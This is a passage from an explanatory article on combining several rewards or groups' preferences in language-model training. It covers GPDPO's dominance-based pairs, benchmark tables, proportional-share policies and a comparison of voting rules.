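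Priority therefore makes the result depend on the quality of one source. If B's annotators misunderstood their instructions, 9,000 comparisons from A could not correct the mistake.

### GPDPO: learning from pairs without a trade-off

*SPA* (2025) gives harmlessness priority over helpfulness, but describes it as infeasible to perfect harmlessness before starting on helpfulness. It approximates the priority by training on pairs in which one response is preferred on both criteria. GPDPO, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, also learns from such pairs, but does not prioritise any reward over another.

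GPDPO builds on methods, such as GDPO, that standardise each reward separately. GD²PO, an earlier extension of GDPO, discards any response that is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. GPDPO recovers some information from those responses. The table shows an invented group of four responses with rewards for correctness (−3 to 3) and length (0 to 1).

| Response | Correctness | Length | Compared with the group averages of 0.75 and 0.70 | GD²PO |
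|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.5 | Above, below | Discards |
| Q | 3 | 0.9 | Above, above | Keeps |
| R | 0 | 0.4 | Below, below | Keeps |
| S | −3 | 1.0 | Below, above | Discards |

Q dominates P because they are equally correct and Q has a higher length reward. P dominates R on both rewards. GPDPO therefore trains on P in both pairs. S is longer but less correct than every other response, so it is in no pairs.

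For each such pair, GPDPO adds a loss similar to DPO's:

−log σ( β [u(better) − u(worse)] ),

where u is the average log ratio, per token, between the response's probability under the current model and under the model that sampled it. This loss has a weight of 0.1 in the total and changes only the probabilities of discarded responses. Kept responses serve as fixed points of comparison.

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to call software tools and tested them on the 597 questions of the API-Bank benchmark. The models trained with two rewards learned from correctness and length, and those trained with three also learned from format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

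| Method | 1.7B, two rewards | 4B, two rewards | 1.7B, three rewards | 4B, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.5 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| GDPO | 61.0 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| GD²PO | 62.5 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| GPDPO | 65.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

GPDPO scored highest in all four settings, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Each score comes from a single run and has a standard error of about 2 points, so no individual lead is convincing, though leading in all four settings is somewhat better evidence.

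An ablation on the smaller model with two rewards suggests that the gain depends on dominance, not only on having extra pairs. When Xu and colleagues ordered the pairs by total reward instead, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, below GD²PO's 62.5%.

How much data a dominance rule keeps depends heavily on whether it allows ties. GD²PO discarded about 9% of responses in training with two rewards and 14% with three. Of these discarded responses, 88% in the two-reward run and 87% in the three-reward run dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group. But in the two-reward run, only 6,374 pairs involving a discarded response had one response that scored strictly higher on both rewards. Allowing a tie on one reward raised the number of pairs to 52,421.

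In 56% of those 52,421 recovered pairs, the responses were equally correct and differed only in length. Because the length reward is higher for longer reasoning, up to 512 words, training on these pairs encouraged longer reasoning without providing a direct signal about correctness.

Adding objectives would quickly reduce the number of usable pairs. If rewards are independent and never tie, one response dominates the other in 50% of pairs with two rewards, 25% with three and 0.2% with ten. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two and three rewards. They also used automatic rewards, which often tie and always score every response. Human annotators disagree more often and rarely all judge the same pair.

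### Shares instead of a single winner

Unanimity leaves pairs unranked when groups disagree about them, while majority and priority rules let one side decide. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each group a share of the model's answers. The paper starts with two responses that are almost equally popular. A model trained without a penalty for drifting from its starting point always gives the slightly more popular response, and a tiny change in the data can make it always give the other. Nash learning has the same problem.

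Ideally, their model would write each response as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data do not reveal those shares, but they do give an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is response i votes for it in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed i's worst result:

u_i = the lowest share of votes that response i gets against any other response.

The model then writes each response with probability u_i divided by the sum of all the u values. In the example with nine annotators, A's worst result is 4/9, B's is 3/9 and C's is 2/9. These add up to 1, so the model writes A 44% of the time, B 33% and C 22%. The method recovers the true shares without a record of who cast which vote.

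A method that sees only pairwise votes cannot always give each group its proper share. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses X, M, Y and the other half rank them Y, M, X. Every pair splits 50–50, so the model writes each response a third of the time, although M is nobody's favourite. If the halves had ranked them M, X, Y and Y, X, M, the votes would have been the same, but nobody's favourite would have been X. Each group still gets two-thirds of its proper share, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee more with three responses.

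The rule respects unanimity and limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with share w can raise the probability of its favourite to at most (1 + w)/2, or 60% for a group of 20%. But the rule cannot always choose a response that beats all the others by majority. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting k that makes the probabilities proportional to u_i · e^(k·u_i). In the example with nine annotators, k = 10 gives A 77%, B 19% and C 4%.

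They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The next table shows the results with k set to 0, against reward-based training for the films and DPO for the language model. The win rate is measured against a random film or the original model. Proportionality is the worst-served group's probability divided by its proper share, so 1 is perfect.

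| Test | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, comparison method | Proportionality, proportional method | Proportionality, comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 78% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Favourite colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Instructions, by expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Instructions, by style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Proportionality greatly reduced the win rate on the films and colours. On ordinary instructions, the two methods hardly differed. In those tests, GPT-4.1 both simulated the preferences and classified the answers, and Kim and colleagues think its errors obscured the effect of k.

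Answering in proportion to users' preferences can satisfy fewer of them than always giving the most popular answer. If 70% of users want one answer and 30% want another, a model that always gives the popular answer satisfies 70% of users, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support satisfies 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% on average. Minority users gain, but they still get the answer they want only 30% of the time. Proportional answers make more sense for requests such as story ideas, where variety is useful in itself, than for questions with a correct answer.

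Careless labels also do more harm under this rule than under a majority vote. If everyone prefers a safe answer to a dangerous one but 5% of labels are wrong, the model writes the dangerous answer 5% of the time.

### What each rule ignores

The table applies the rules to the nine annotators and to the earlier case in which 70% of people value an option at +1 and 30% value it at −4. It assumes that everyone always votes for the response they value more.

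| Rule | Nine annotators | 70/30 case | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Settles no pair | No verdict | Every contested pair |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | Chooses the option | The minority on each pair it accepts |
| Priority for one group | B, C, A if the group of three decides | Rejects the option if the 30% decide | Everyone else, except in ties |
| Proportional shares | A 44%, B 33%, C 22% | Option 70%, alternative 30% | Preferences below first place, as far as the target is concerned |

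None of these rules considers how strong a preference is, so every result in the table would stay the same if the minority's value fell from −4 to −100. Priority can protect a minority with a great deal at stake if the developer identifies it in advance.

Unanimity is too weak to train on by itself when many people are involved, but it can serve as a check on any other method, including weighting, normalisation and pooling. A developer can set aside pairs on which several careful annotators all agreed and count how often the finished reward model reverses their preference. This requires only a modest number of pairs with repeated labels.
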